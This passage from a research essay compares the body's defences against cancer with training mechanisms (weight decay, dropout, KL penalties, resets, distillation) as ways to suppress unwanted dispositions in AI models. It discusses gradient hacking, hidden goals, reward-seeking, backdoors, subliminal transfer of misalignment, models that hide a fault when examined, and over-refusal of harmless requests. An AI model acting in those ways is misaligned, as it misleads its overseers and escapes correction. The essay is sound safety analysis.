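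Weight decay also seems to matter less once a network has learned the general solution. In *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026), removing it from a network that had already generalized lowered accuracy by only 0.009. At that stage, weight decay mainly compressed the way the network stored information.

How long the competition takes depends on the training settings. In *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026) calculated that the delay is inversely proportional to the learning rate (the size of each step) multiplied by the weight decay, so doubling either one halves the delay. Thousands of small networks followed this rule when the decay was weak. Too much decay stopped the networks from generalizing, and even more decay stopped them from fitting the training examples.

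This rule suggests that weight decay does little during the reinforcement learning of a language model. With a typical learning rate of one in a million and a typical decay of 0.1, each update shrinks a parameter by one part in ten million. After 10,000 updates, a parameter that training no longer supports would still have 99.9 percent of its size. Weight decay has time to act during pretraining, which uses much larger learning rates.

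Weight decay can also change how a network stores a solution without changing the solution itself. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) studied a layer of 256 neurons that had learned this kind of addition. Neurons fell out of use when their learning signal was weak compared with the decay, and the network ended up relying on the equivalent of about 154 neurons. When they gave every neuron an equally strong signal, the network used about 254 and still added by the same method. It also tolerated the deletion of random neurons better. If language models behave similarly, weight decay might make an unwanted disposition easier to prune by concentrating it in fewer places.

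Weight decay therefore changes what selection favors rather than reducing the supply of new dispositions. Among equally accurate solutions, it gives an advantage to the one that needs the smallest parameters.

### Dropout and recombination

Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units during each training update, so the rest have to produce the answer without them. All the units are available again after training. Geoffrey Hinton, Nitish Srivastava and the method's other inventors compared it with sexual reproduction. Sexual reproduction breaks up sets of genes that work well together, which an asexual parent would pass on whole. Yet most complex animals reproduce sexually, possibly because this favors genes that work well with many different other genes. Dropout should similarly favor units that are useful in many combinations over units that depend on a few particular others.

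Elmore, who compared gradient hacking with cancer and meiotic drive, considers recombination the main way that genomes keep their genes working for the organism. Recombination mixes the chromosomes inherited from each parent when the body makes eggs and sperm. This soon separates a gene that spreads at the organism's expense from the neighboring genes that help it do so, whereas a gene that improves whatever organism it ends up in doesn't depend on particular neighbors. Elmore sees no direct counterpart to recombination in gradient descent.

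A commenter suggested dropout as a partial analogue of DNA repair. If part of a model protected itself from training, dropout would keep disabling some of its units, so its parts could not rely on each other. The commenter also warned that dropout might reward such a subsystem for developing spare copies.

Suppose a subsystem needs five particular units, and dropout switches off 10 percent of all units at random in each update. All five are on in only 59 percent of updates. If the model has three separate copies of the subsystem, at least one is complete in 93 percent of updates. Dropout therefore puts a fragile subsystem at a disadvantage, but redundancy removes most of that disadvantage and would also make the subsystem harder to prune later.

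Elmore's claim still seems right in the stricter sense. Recombination brings together genes from two parents and separates a useful mutation from harmful ones nearby, so selection can act on each. Dropout only silences units temporarily, and the remaining units still share one score. The comparison also involves a different conflict from cancer, because recombination restrains conflict among genes from one generation of animals to the next. It gives a tissue little help, since body cells normally copy their whole genome when they divide, and a driver mutation stays linked to its passenger mutations.

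Dropout adds randomness to training and changes which circuits do well, but it doesn't distinguish good dispositions from bad ones. Neither Elmore nor the commenter offers an experiment. Many developers also pretrain large language models without dropout, so it can't be protecting those models.

### A penalty for leaving the starting model

In reinforcement learning, developers often subtract a penalty from the reward for departing from the starting model. They measure the departure with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the new model's responses. Here π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gives response y, and π(y) is the new model's probability. Training then tries to maximize

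Σ π(y)r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y))

where r(y) is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best possible model. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the derivation adds a term λ(Σ π(y) − 1), where λ is a constant chosen to make them do so. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each π(y) is zero:

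r(y) − β[ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1] + λ = 0

Solving for π(y) and collecting the constants gives

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β)

The best model is the starting model with each response reweighted according to its reward. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) points out that physicists call this form the Boltzmann distribution. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the starting model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it.

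Suppose 1 percent of responses show some behavior, and each earns 0.5 more reward than the other responses. The starting odds are 1 to 99, and the formula multiplies them by exp(0.5/β). If β is 0.1, the factor is about 148 and the behavior rises to 60 percent of responses. If β is 0.5, the factor is about 2.7 and the behavior stops at 2.7 percent, however long training continues. The table gives the ceiling for other cases with the same reward advantage.

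| Starting prevalence | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.2% | 13% | 96% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 11% | 60% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 23% | 58% | 94% | over 99.9% |

The replicator equation gives the same formula. If each variant's growth rate equals its reward, its share after time t is proportional to its starting share times exp(r·t). The penalized optimum is therefore what unpenalized selection would produce if it stopped at time 1/β. Compared with the body's protections, the penalty acts like one that shortens the competition between variants without preventing them from arising or changing which has the advantage.

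This equivalence may help explain an observation in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) that explicit penalties often add little compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance. The paper cites a finding that, at a given distance, the penalty increased the measured reward but not the quality the reward was meant to measure.

The ceiling applies equally to useful behavior. With β at 0.5, a correct method that starts at 1 percent and earns one point more than the alternatives would reach only about 7 percent. *DAPO* (2025), which presents an open system for reinforcement learning, drops the penalty for this kind of reason. A model that learns long chains of reasoning has to move far from where it started, and the paper describes the restriction as unnecessary.

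In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training easily collapsed without the penalty, and a β of only 0.0001 prevented this. But a penalty this small hardly limits selection. With an advantage of 0.5, it would allow the odds to grow by a factor of exp(5,000). *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a small β can also push a model toward giving only a few of the many correct answers.

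Developers can also raise the ceiling during training by replacing the starting model in the formula with the current one. With β at 0.5, each reset allows the odds to grow by another factor of 2.7. The behavior from the example could then reach 60 percent by the end of the fifth stage, the same as with a β of 0.1 and no resets. A disposition that the original penalty would have kept rare can therefore spread one stage at a time. Developers still have a reason to use resets, because *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that they worked better than a fixed or steadily falling β.

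### What the penalty does to broad misbehavior

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, added the penalty to supervised fine-tuning. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on subtly harmful answers in one subject and then asked it general questions. When they trained it on bad legal advice, 25.3 percent of its general answers were misaligned without the penalty and 2.2 percent with it. Results for medicine and security were similar.

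The penalty also reduced the learning that the training was meant to produce, cutting the rate of harmful answers to legal questions from 22.7 to 8.7 percent. The researchers wanted to preserve this kind of narrow learning because a customer's harmless task might be just as unusual. They tested this with algebra problems in which the operation symbols had swapped meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30 to 38 percent accuracy on the three swapped versions, while the penalized model scored 1 percent or less. The penalized model easily learned to answer questions in Faroese, so the penalty may only block learning that contradicts the starting model's existing behavior.

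Mixing in 5 percent ordinary helpful examples worked better overall. The examples were chosen because deliberately misaligned models assigned them much lower probability than the original model did. This cut broad misalignment by about 94 percent on average without preventing the models from learning the algebra. The penalty weakens selection for every change, while the added examples select against one particular change. But each of these scores comes from a single run, and choosing the examples required misaligned models for comparison.

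Like DNA repair, the penalty pulls a system back toward its original state. But a large enough reward outweighs the penalty, while a repair enzyme works the same way whether or not a mutation would help the cell. Both also preserve faults present at the start. If the starting model already misbehaves in 10 percent of cases, the penalty holds the rate near 10 percent unless the reward disfavors the misbehavior.

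### Does simplicity favor unwanted goals?

When two motivations earn the same reward by producing the same responses, the penalty does not change the balance between them. Another bias in training, such as one toward simpler solutions, might then favor one of them. People disagree about whether this would help, partly because "simple" can mean small parameters, a short description or few steps of reasoning.

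Getting a high score is a simple goal, whereas what developers want has many conditions and exceptions. This is part of Redwood Research's argument that training may produce reward-seeking. Work on grokking suggests another reason. A collection of local habits resembles a memorizing circuit because each new environment requires another habit, while reward-seeking covers them all. With enough environments, the general strategy should become more efficient. But sincerely wanting to do what developers intend is also a general motivation, so this argument counts against piecemeal habits without showing that the general motivation will be a bad one.

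On the other hand, a model with a hidden long-term goal must work out in each task that behaving well serves that goal for now, and must recognize when it can safely stop behaving well. A model whose goal is just to do the task well needs none of this extra reasoning, so a preference for small circuits or short reasoning should favor it. The model also learns what people mean by honesty and helpfulness during pretraining, so adopting those ideas as a goal might take only a small change to its parameters, even though writing them out would take volumes.

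The obvious objection is that pretraining has also taught the model about graders, tests and deceit, and that a capable model needs to plan anyway, so a hidden goal might require very little additional machinery. How much it would require is an empirical question. The experiments on grokking can't answer it because they involve two clearly separated kinds of circuit, while a language model has many circuits that each contribute something. Even in the small networks, efficiency varied considerably with the random starting point.

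There is therefore better reason to expect general solutions over piecemeal ones than to expect good goals over bad ones, or bad ones over good. Even the preference for general solutions depends on the data. In ungrokking, a network can lose a general solution when later training covers too few cases, even though the solution still gets all of those cases right. A narrow final stage of training might likewise remove a good disposition that a model learned from broad training, and the scores from that stage would not show the loss.

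## Single-cell beginnings, resets and retraining

DNA repair and the body's other protections only slow somatic evolution, so an old body contains many mutant clones. Children inherit almost none of the mutations in these clones, because each child develops from a single fertilized egg and only mutations in the cells that produce eggs and sperm can be passed on. Developers can also start over, by resetting a model's parameters or by training a new model to imitate the old one. How well this works depends on what carries over from the old model.

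### Why most animals begin as one cell

If a body grew from a mixture of cells, selection could act on the differences between them immediately. Suppose each new body starts from k cells chosen at random from a large population, and let V be the variance of some inherited trait among the cells of that population. The average trait value of the k starting cells then has a variance of V/k, which is the variation between bodies. The remaining variation, an expected share of 1 − 1/k, lies within bodies.

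| Founding cells | Variation within bodies | Variation between bodies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 90% | 10% |
| 100 | 99% | 1% |

The split matters because selection within a body can favor cells that make the whole body worse. Suppose a cheater mutation gives a cell an advantage s over the other cells in its body, but lowers the body's output of offspring by c times the cheaters' share of its cells. If s and c are small, the cheaters' share of the whole population changes each generation by about

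V[s(1 − 1/k) − c/k]

Cheaters therefore spread only if k is greater than 1 + c/s. If the harm c is five times the advantage s, they spread when each body starts from seven cells and decline when it starts from five. When a body starts from one cell, cheaters have no cooperating cells to exploit until new mutations arise. Grosberg and Strathmann (2007), in *The Evolution of Multicellularity*, consider development from one cell perhaps the most important defense against such conflict.

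New mutations arise as the body grows, so a clean start doesn't last. In 1987 the biologist Leo Buss argued that many animals limit the damage by setting aside their germ line, the cells that will produce eggs and sperm, early in development, so mutants that arise later in other parts of the body can't enter it. Richard Michod and Denis Roze later used mathematical models to show how such an arrangement could evolve because it reduces conflict among cells. Michod (2022) counts a separate germ line and the policing of cells among the first functions of the group rather than of its members. Early separation helps, but plants manage without it, perhaps partly because their cell walls keep mutant cells from moving around.

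Growing from a single cell doesn't guarantee a well-organized body either. Each colony of volvocine green algae grows from one cell, but according to *In the Light of Evolution* (2007), only the larger colonies have some cells that specialize in reproduction and others that don't reproduce. Starting from one cell also doesn't correct faults that the cell already carries. A child who inherits a faulty copy of the retinoblastoma gene has it in every cell.

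### Cheaters in slime molds and fungi

Some organisms form a body by gathering existing cells, so biologists can test what happens when those cells are unrelated. The amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* lives in soil as a single cell until food runs out, when thousands of amoebae come together and build a fruiting body. About a fifth die to form a stalk. The rest become spores, which the stalk lifts so they can disperse. A cheater is a lineage that contributes more than its fair share of the spores.

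In 2011 Jennie Kuzdzal-Fick and colleagues published an experiment whose conditions made cheating easy. According to *Parallel evolution of the G protein-coupled receptor GrlG* (Walker, Sherpa and colleagues, 2023), Kuzdzal-Fick's team started 24 lines from one clone and grew them for 31 rounds, or about 290 generations. Each round began with a million thoroughly mixed spores, so a new mutant nearly always landed among cells it could exploit. By the end, 19 of the 24 lines cheated their ancestor when mixed with it. On average, 31 percent of the clones in a line could no longer build a fruiting body by themselves, and in one line the figure was 69 percent.

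To test whether these mutants were simply better at eating bacteria, Walker and colleagues evolved further lines while preventing the multicellular stage. The mutants hardly increased, so their advantage probably came from cheating. In the original lines, one gene, *grlG*, had 15 different mutations while each of the other affected genes had only one, which is hard to explain by chance.

Biologists have found no cheaters of this dependent kind in the wild, where most fruiting bodies consist of close relatives. A cheater mostly meets copies of itself and fails along with them. Even when it finds partners to exploit, the mixed fruiting bodies probably work less well, as *In the social amoeba Dictyostelium discoideum, shortened stalks* reports.

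The amoeba experiment had no matching lines with closely related cells. Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen (2016) made that comparison in the bread mold *Neurospora crassa*, in *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters*. The mold's colonies are networks of filaments, and when colonies touch, they can fuse and mix their nuclei. The researchers grew eight lines of a normal strain that could fuse and eight of a mutant that couldn't, and transferred spores to fresh plates 31 times.

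Spore production fell in all eight fusing lines, by a factor of three on average, but did not change significantly in the lines that couldn't fuse. Every fusing line contained cheaters, which generally grew more slowly and made fewer spores when alone but did well when mixed with the ancestor. Two made about 7 and 64 times fewer spores when alone. Three cheaters tested against an ancestor that couldn't fuse with them had no significant advantage.

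Both sets of lines passed through single spores at every transfer, so a one-cell stage alone did not protect them from cheaters. The descendants of each spore also had to stay separate, so that poor growth would put a colony of cheaters at a disadvantage. When colonies fused, the cheaters shared what colonies that grew better had produced.

### Cancers that outlive their bodies

A few cancers escape this system by moving from one animal to another. A venereal tumor of dogs began in one dog thousands of years ago and has spread ever since, mainly through mating. Its cells descend from that first dog rather than from the dogs that now carry them. Tasmanian devils pass on facial tumors when they bite each other, and some shellfish catch a leukemia-like cancer from cells in seawater.

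Such cancers are rare because tumor cells seldom have a route into another body, and the new host's immune system usually rejects foreign tissue. In the more common devil tumor, the cells display few of the molecules that would identify them as foreign. A fresh start removes a fault only if the fault cannot return by another route. Devil pups begin as single cells and are born without the tumor, but this does not protect them from catching it later.

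### Resetting a network

Developers usually reset parameters because a network that has trained for a long time may become bad at learning. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) studied programs that learn tasks such as controlling a simulated robot by storing their past experience and training on it repeatedly. In one test, a program collected only 100 steps of experience and updated itself on them 100,000 times. It had still not recovered after almost a million further steps.

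The researchers also gave a fresh network the experience stored by a different program that had performed badly, and the fresh network learned quickly. The data were good enough, so the problem lay in the old parameters. To fix this, the researchers reset the last layers of the network at regular intervals, or the whole network if it was small, and kept the stored experience. This raised the main performance score by 26 to 34 percent for three learning algorithms.

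In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2023) trained networks to tell two kinds of picture apart, in 2,000 such tasks in a row. Accuracy fell from 89 percent on an early task to 77 percent on the last, about what a simple linear network achieves. The published version, *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), also reports the decline in reinforcement learning. The group's remedy, continual backpropagation, resets a small fraction of the least-used units after every example, and it appeared to preserve the ability to learn indefinitely. An older method, shrink and perturb, also helped in many cases. It multiplies every parameter by a number slightly below 1 and adds a little random noise.

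These experiments measured accuracy and reward, and none tracked an unwanted disposition. They do show that a reset can remove effects of early training that further training fails to undo, which is encouraging for anyone worried about dispositions that resist correction. But the choice of what to reset matters. Continual backpropagation does not reset the units that contribute most, so it would probably leave a disposition that earns reward in place. It might work better against a disposition that stays idle during training, if that disposition has its own units.

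### Why the same disposition can grow back

Nikishin and colleagues' programs recovered quickly after each reset, in some cases within a few thousand steps, because they kept their stored experience. When the researchers erased that experience too, performance suffered badly. An unwanted disposition can likewise return after a reset or a rollback if the tasks and the reward stay the same.

In a simple model of policy-gradient training, rare behaviors spread slowly at first. A disposition that starts at 1 percent of rollouts and would reach 50 percent after 100 days of training reaches only about 2 percent after 50 days. If developers return to the starting checkpoint every 50 days, the disposition never becomes common. The resets also prevent a useful skill from becoming common if it starts equally rare and earns the same reward.

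Unlike an animal, a developer wants to keep most of the changes made since the last fresh start. Resets therefore need to be paired with a method for carrying over useful abilities, and most such methods could carry over unwanted dispositions too.

### Distilling into a fresh network

Distillation is the obvious candidate, because the new model learns from the old one's outputs and needn't inherit its parameters. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether distillation could make the removal of a capability last. They trained a small language model on English and Korean text and tried to remove its knowledge of Korean. In another experiment, they trained a model on arithmetic and tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction.

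The researchers began with an ideal teacher model that had never seen the unwanted material. They trained two students to imitate it, one starting from the model that already had both abilities and the other from random parameters. Both students came to match the teacher's outputs almost perfectly. When the researchers then fine-tuned each student on the unwanted material, the one that started from the existing model quickly regained the unwanted ability, while the one that started from random parameters learned it about as slowly as the teacher. Models that behave almost identically can therefore differ greatly in which abilities a little training restores.

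Developers usually don't have an ideal teacher, so Lee and colleagues also used models that had been through ordinary unlearning. Distilling these into fresh networks also made relearning much slower, though how much slower depended on how well the unlearning had worked. In arithmetic, the best method left the teacher with 80 percent accuracy on the wanted problems and 1.3 percent on the unwanted ones. Another method left it with 62 and 6.8 percent, and the student distilled from that teacher was less resistant to relearning.

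Training a large model from random parameters is expensive, so the researchers looked for a compromise. Their method, UNDO, shrinks the parameters of the unlearned model, adds noise, and then repairs the damaged copy by distillation. The starting point is

θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN

where θ stands for the old parameters, N for random ones, α for the amount of damage and β for the strength of the noise. When α is 0 nothing changes, and when α and β are both 1 the network starts from scratch. More damage made relearning slower but the repair longer. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60 to 80 percent of the computation.

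The advantage was smaller on a more realistic test, in which the researchers removed knowledge relevant to biological and cyber weapons from Google's Gemma 2 model. UNDO made relearning harder, but general knowledge scores fell by 4.88 percent on average, and some other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they repaired the model with too little data.

These tests all measured capabilities. Distillation doesn't pass on a capability that the teacher no longer displays, because the student has nothing to imitate. The same might hold for a disposition that appears only under rare conditions, such as a hidden backdoor, if those conditions never occur in the distillation data. But a disposition that the teacher displays would pass to the student like any other behavior, and there is strong evidence against relying on careful filtering of the teacher's outputs to prevent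 this.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning. They made a language model, the teacher, favor owls and had it produce sequences of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and trained a second model, the student, on them. The student came to favor owls too. Numbers, computer code and written reasoning from a misaligned teacher passed on misalignment in the same way. In these experiments, the effect appeared when teacher and student started from the same model, but not when their starting parameters were unrelated. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) has since reported the effect in seven more tasks.

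A simplified version of Cloud's explanation shows why a shared start matters. Suppose the teacher's parameters differ from the student's by a small change Δ. Their outputs on some input then differ by about JΔ, where J measures how strongly each output responds to each parameter. If the student takes a small gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters move in the direction JᵀJΔ. The dot product of that direction with Δ is (JΔ)·(JΔ), which can't be negative because it is a sum of squares. Imitating the teacher on any subject therefore moves the student's parameters toward the teacher's, or at least not away from them. This isn't guaranteed if the two start from different parameters.

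Later work has shown that a shared start isn't strictly necessary. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) repeated the number experiment on small models and measured how much probability each student assigned to the teacher's favorite animal. It compared the students with controls trained on numbers from an unbiased model.

| Teacher and student | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
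|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Different starting parameters and order of training data | 19% | 0.8 points |

So a fresh start greatly weakened the effect here. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) found something similar in small digit-recognition networks. A student that had covertly acquired its teacher's skill reached 64.3 percent accuracy. Accuracy fell to 34.8 percent when the researchers averaged in a second teacher with a different starting point, and to 19.8 percent with five.

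Yet *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) transferred false identities from a Qwen teacher to a Gemma student through data that never named those identities. With enough data, each of the five identities ranked first. The paper warns developers not to rely on a different base model as a safeguard.

Some results suggest that the effect is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it depended on the size of the adapter used in training and vanished when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers about favorite animals with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9 percent without a system prompt. The model's original rate was 8.9 percent. Tang, Anand and Paulo did get transfer when they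 trained all the parameters, so the title of Nief and Fu's paper is probably too strong. But the paper's finding about prompts implies that a standard test could easily miss an inherited trait.

The method of distillation also matters. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher only supplies probabilities for what should come next. When Tang, Anand and Paulo used this method, preferences passed between different models about as readily as between copies of one model, even though the student never read anything the teacher wrote. This is partly because the teacher can raise the probability of the word "bear" even where the student's text doesn't mention one. Excluding animal names from the comparison sharply reduced the transfer.

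In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) tested the method with a more serious trait. They fine-tuned a Llama model on bad advice until 83.3 percent of its answers on their test were misaligned, then used it to teach a copy of the original model, whose rate was 6.7 percent. After on-policy distillation on harmless prompts, the student's rate rose to 67.2 percent. When the prompts were mathematics problems, it rose to 24.5 percent. In a similar experiment with a Qwen model, they discarded every misaligned response before the student could learn from it, and the misalignment spread just as much.

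Subliminal learning is the nearest thing in AI to a transmissible cancer, since a disposition can spread through a model's outputs and outlive the model in which it arose. The comparison is inexact because a tumor cell physically enters its new host, while training makes the student's own parameters more like the teacher's. Improvements can also spread this way. When Askin and colleagues gave misaligned students a well-behaved teacher, the students returned almost to their original rates.

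### How Reflection AI merged two experts

Reflection AI used on-policy distillation to make the final version of Beam. The company had trained two experts separately, one for reasoning and for long tasks with tools, and one for helpful and safe conversation. To combine them, it went back to a checkpoint from an earlier stage of training and fine-tuned that model on data from both experts, including responses they had written. This student then produced 4,096 rollouts per update, and its only reward for each rollout came from the probabilities an expert supplied.

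The reasoning expert taught the student programming and mathematics, the conversation expert taught it conversation and safety, and each taught it on half of the instruction-following rollouts. The student broadly matched both experts. On two software engineering tests, for example, it scored 67.1 percent against the reasoning expert's 62.2, and 40.2 percent against 43.4.

This resembles a new generation in that the experts' parameters were never copied into the student, which could learn from them only through their outputs. But the student did not start from scratch, and the outputs carried a lot of information because they included each expert's full set of probabilities at every step. Askin and colleagues' results suggest that a hidden disposition in either expert could have passed to the student.

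Reflection AI measured two dispositions across the merger. Reinforcement learning had made the conversation expert refuse harmful requests 8.3 percent more often, in relative terms, but comply with harmless ones 10.5 percent less often. During the merger, refusals of harmful requests fell by 4.4 percent and compliance with harmless requests rose by 9.9 percent. So the student did not simply copy the conversation expert, even though that was its only teacher on safety. In this case distillation undid much of the expert's excessive caution and some of its useful caution.

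The company also checked for what it calls split-braining, in which a merged model behaves like one expert or the other depending on superficial features of the prompt. When the engineers embedded hard reasoning problems in ordinary conversation, the models still reasoned well. However, they sometimes did not respond to small changes in a prompt, such as a request for a different output format, and needed stronger cues to behave like the conversation expert. The engineers concluded that some habits tied to the reasoning expert's prompts were deeply ingrained. An unwanted habit tied to such prompts might be equally persistent, and a test of reasoning ability would not reveal it.

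### Selection among whole models

A single-cell beginning puts a harmful mutation in every cell of some bodies and no cell of others, and selection among the bodies then removes it. This worked in the bread mold because the traits that helped a nucleus spread within a colony differed from those that helped the colony reproduce. A cheating nucleus gained from its neighbors' growth, but a colony made only of cheaters produced few spores.

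Training several models separately, or distilling several students, likewise gives developers whole models to choose from. Suppose each run has a two-in-three chance of acquiring some bad habit, the rate at which Soubki and colleagues' models learned to copy suggestions that were usually right. If the runs are independent, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one of five models will be free of the habit. Developers can then keep that model if they can identify it.

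The training reward won't identify it if the habit earns reward. The choice has to depend on something the training didn't reward, such as a separate examination of the model's behavior or internal workings.

Even a good examination changes the kind of fault that remains. Suppose half of all runs produce a model with a harmful disposition, and one in ten of those models behaves well whenever it is examined. If the examination catches the rest and passes every sound model, about 9 percent of the models that pass will have the disposition, down from 50 percent before the examination. But all of those harmful models will be ones that hide the disposition when examined, and a student distilled from one may inherit the fault.

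Reflection AI's approach lets developers evaluate each expert before combining them, while they can still reject one and retrain it. After the merger, the combined model can use one expert's abilities when acting on a fault from the other, much as a cheating nucleus in a fused colony benefits from the other nuclei. Developers can then no longer discard the fault without discarding both experts' work.

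## What suppression costs and where the comparison fails

Before adapting the body's protections against cancer, an AI developer would want to know how well they work and what drawbacks they have. Biologists can judge their effectiveness by comparing animals, or tissues within one animal, that have very different numbers of cells.

### Do larger animals get more cancer?

If every cell had the same chance of turning cancerous, animals with more cells would get more cancer. Within a species they do. Tall people have higher rates than short people, and large dogs have higher rates than small dogs. But in the 1970s the epidemiologist Richard Peto pointed out that the pattern did not seem to hold between species, which biologists call Peto's paradox. A human has about 1,000 times as many cells as a mouse and lives over 30 times as long, yet has a similar risk of cancer.

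Lynch (2025) explains in *Peto's paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)* that many cancers need five or six mutations, so risk should rise with body size multiplied by the sixth power of lifespan. An elephant weighs about 1,300 times as much as a rock hyrax, a close relative, and lives about three times as long. By this rule its risk should be over a million times higher, but about 4.5 percent of each species have cancer. (The commentary gives 13 million, apparently because of an arithmetic slip.) Slower mutation could account for much of the discrepancy. Cagan and colleagues found that longer-lived mammals gain fewer mutations per year. If that exactly offset their longer lives, the sixth-power term would disappear, but the factor of 1,300 for size would remain.

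The largest study of deaths, *Cancer risk across mammals* (Vincze, Colchero and colleagues, 2021), supports Peto. It used zoo records of 110,148 adults from 191 species, including post-mortem results for 11,840 animals. The risk of dying from cancer was about 3 percent lower for each doubling of body mass, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Mass explained less than 1 percent of the variation between species. Diet mattered more, and mammals that often ate other mammals had the highest risk.

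Butler, Baker and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates* (2025), which covered 263 species of amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals. Larger species had more malignant tumors. They modeled the number of tumors found in each species and accounted for how many bodies pathologists had examined, whereas most earlier studies compared percentages. *Cancer Prevalence across Vertebrates* (2025) also found more malignant tumors in larger species, but only after controlling for the length of pregnancy.

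The studies disagree partly because they counted different things. Vincze and colleagues counted only cancers that contributed to an animal's death, while Butler and colleagues counted all malignant tumors, fatal or not. In *Towards a more robust comparative oncology*, Dujon, Biro and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed seven data sets and found both patterns in mammals, with larger species having more malignant tumors but fewer deaths from cancer. The size of each effect was very uncertain. With fewer than 25 bodies from a species, it is hard to tell a true rate of 10 percent from zero.

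Even if larger species get more cancer, their cancer rates rise far less than their cell numbers. Simons (2025), in *Peto's paradox's relevance is off the scale*, reads Butler and colleagues' results as a rise from about 2.5 to 7 percent as body mass increases roughly 3,000-fold. If every cell instead had a one in a million chance of becoming malignant, about 1 percent of animals with 10,000 cells would get cancer, compared with 63 percent of those with a million cells and 95 percent of those with three million.

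Butler and colleagues' analysis suggests that large animals have better protection. Birds and mammals whose ancestors changed size quickly have less cancer than their mass predicts. The Asian elephant has 56 percent less, which is the rate expected for an animal a tenth of its size. So size probably does make a difference, but large animals still get far less cancer than their cell numbers would suggest. The comparison can't show which protections are responsible.

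### Cancer risk across tissues

Tissues within one person show a similar pattern. Demeter and colleagues discuss data on 31 human tissues in which a hundredfold increase in stem-cell divisions is associated with only about a tenfold increase in cancer. Each division in the tissue with more divisions is about a tenth as likely to lead to cancer. All these tissues have the same genome, so extra copies of a tumor suppressor gene can't explain the difference. It could come from how the tissues arrange their stem cells and progenitors, although exposure to smoke, sunlight or viruses also varies between tissues.

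The researchers who collected the data instead attributed most of the risk to bad luck, because the number of divisions correlated strongly with cancer risk. Derényi and Szöllősi argue that this is a misreading of a correlation between logarithms. On logarithmic scales, a perfect correlation could mean that risk rises tenfold or a hundredfold for every hundredfold rise in divisions, so we can't tell from the correlation alone how much of the risk is unavoidable.

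### Why a body needs some competition

Overactive p53 made mice age early, so suppressing cancer can seriously harm an animal. Nelson and Masel (2017), in *Intercellular competition and the inevitability of multicellular aging*, argue that some such harm is unavoidable. Most mutations that affect a cell damage its basic functions, and competition removes these cells because healthier neighbors outgrow them. But competition also favors cells that stop using resources to support the rest of the body, which eventually leads to cancer. If the body prevents competition, failing cells accumulate.

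They describe each cell by two traits. Its vigor, v, is how well it functions, and its cooperation, c, is how much of its output goes to the body. If the tissue stays the same size, the Price equation gives the change in the average of each trait:

Δv̄ = (α/f̄)·Cov(v, f) + m_v

Δc̄ = (α/f̄)·Cov(c, f) + m_c

Here f is a cell's ability to compete, f̄ is its average, and α is the share of cells that compete. m_v and m_c are the average effects of new mutations on vigor and cooperation, and both are negative because random changes usually do harm. If no cells compete, α is zero and vigor declines. When cells do compete, vigorous cells do better, so Cov(v, f) is positive and can offset the damage to vigor. But cooperative cells do worse, so Cov(c, f) is negative and cooperation declines faster than it would through mutation alone.

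Michaels and Mahadevan (2022), in *Optimal intercellular competition in senescence and cancer*, solve a related model exactly. The table below gives the state of a tissue after 3,000 time steps, calculated from their equations. In this example, a cell loses its vigor at a rate of one in 1,000 per step and its cooperation at one in 100,000, and cooperation lowers a cell's growth rate by 30 percent. The strength of competition is the growth rate of the fastest-growing cells.

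| Strength of competition | Vigorous cells | Cooperative cells | Cells that are both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 97% | 5% |
| 0.002 | 36% | 92% | 34% |
| 0.004 | 64% | 77% | 49% |
| 0.008 | 82% | 15% | 12% |
| 0.02 | 93% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The body does best with moderate competition among its cells. The best level is lower when cooperating puts a cell at a greater disadvantage, and when the body has to last longer, because uncooperative cells then have more time to spread. If cooperating doesn't disadvantage a cell at all, more competition is always better.

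Some real animals fit the argument. In an adult nematode worm, only the germ-line cells divide, and Nelson and Masel note that only those cells get cancer. Adult fruit flies get cancer in the gut, where cells still divide, but not in tissues whose cells are rarely or never replaced.

### How inevitable is the decline?

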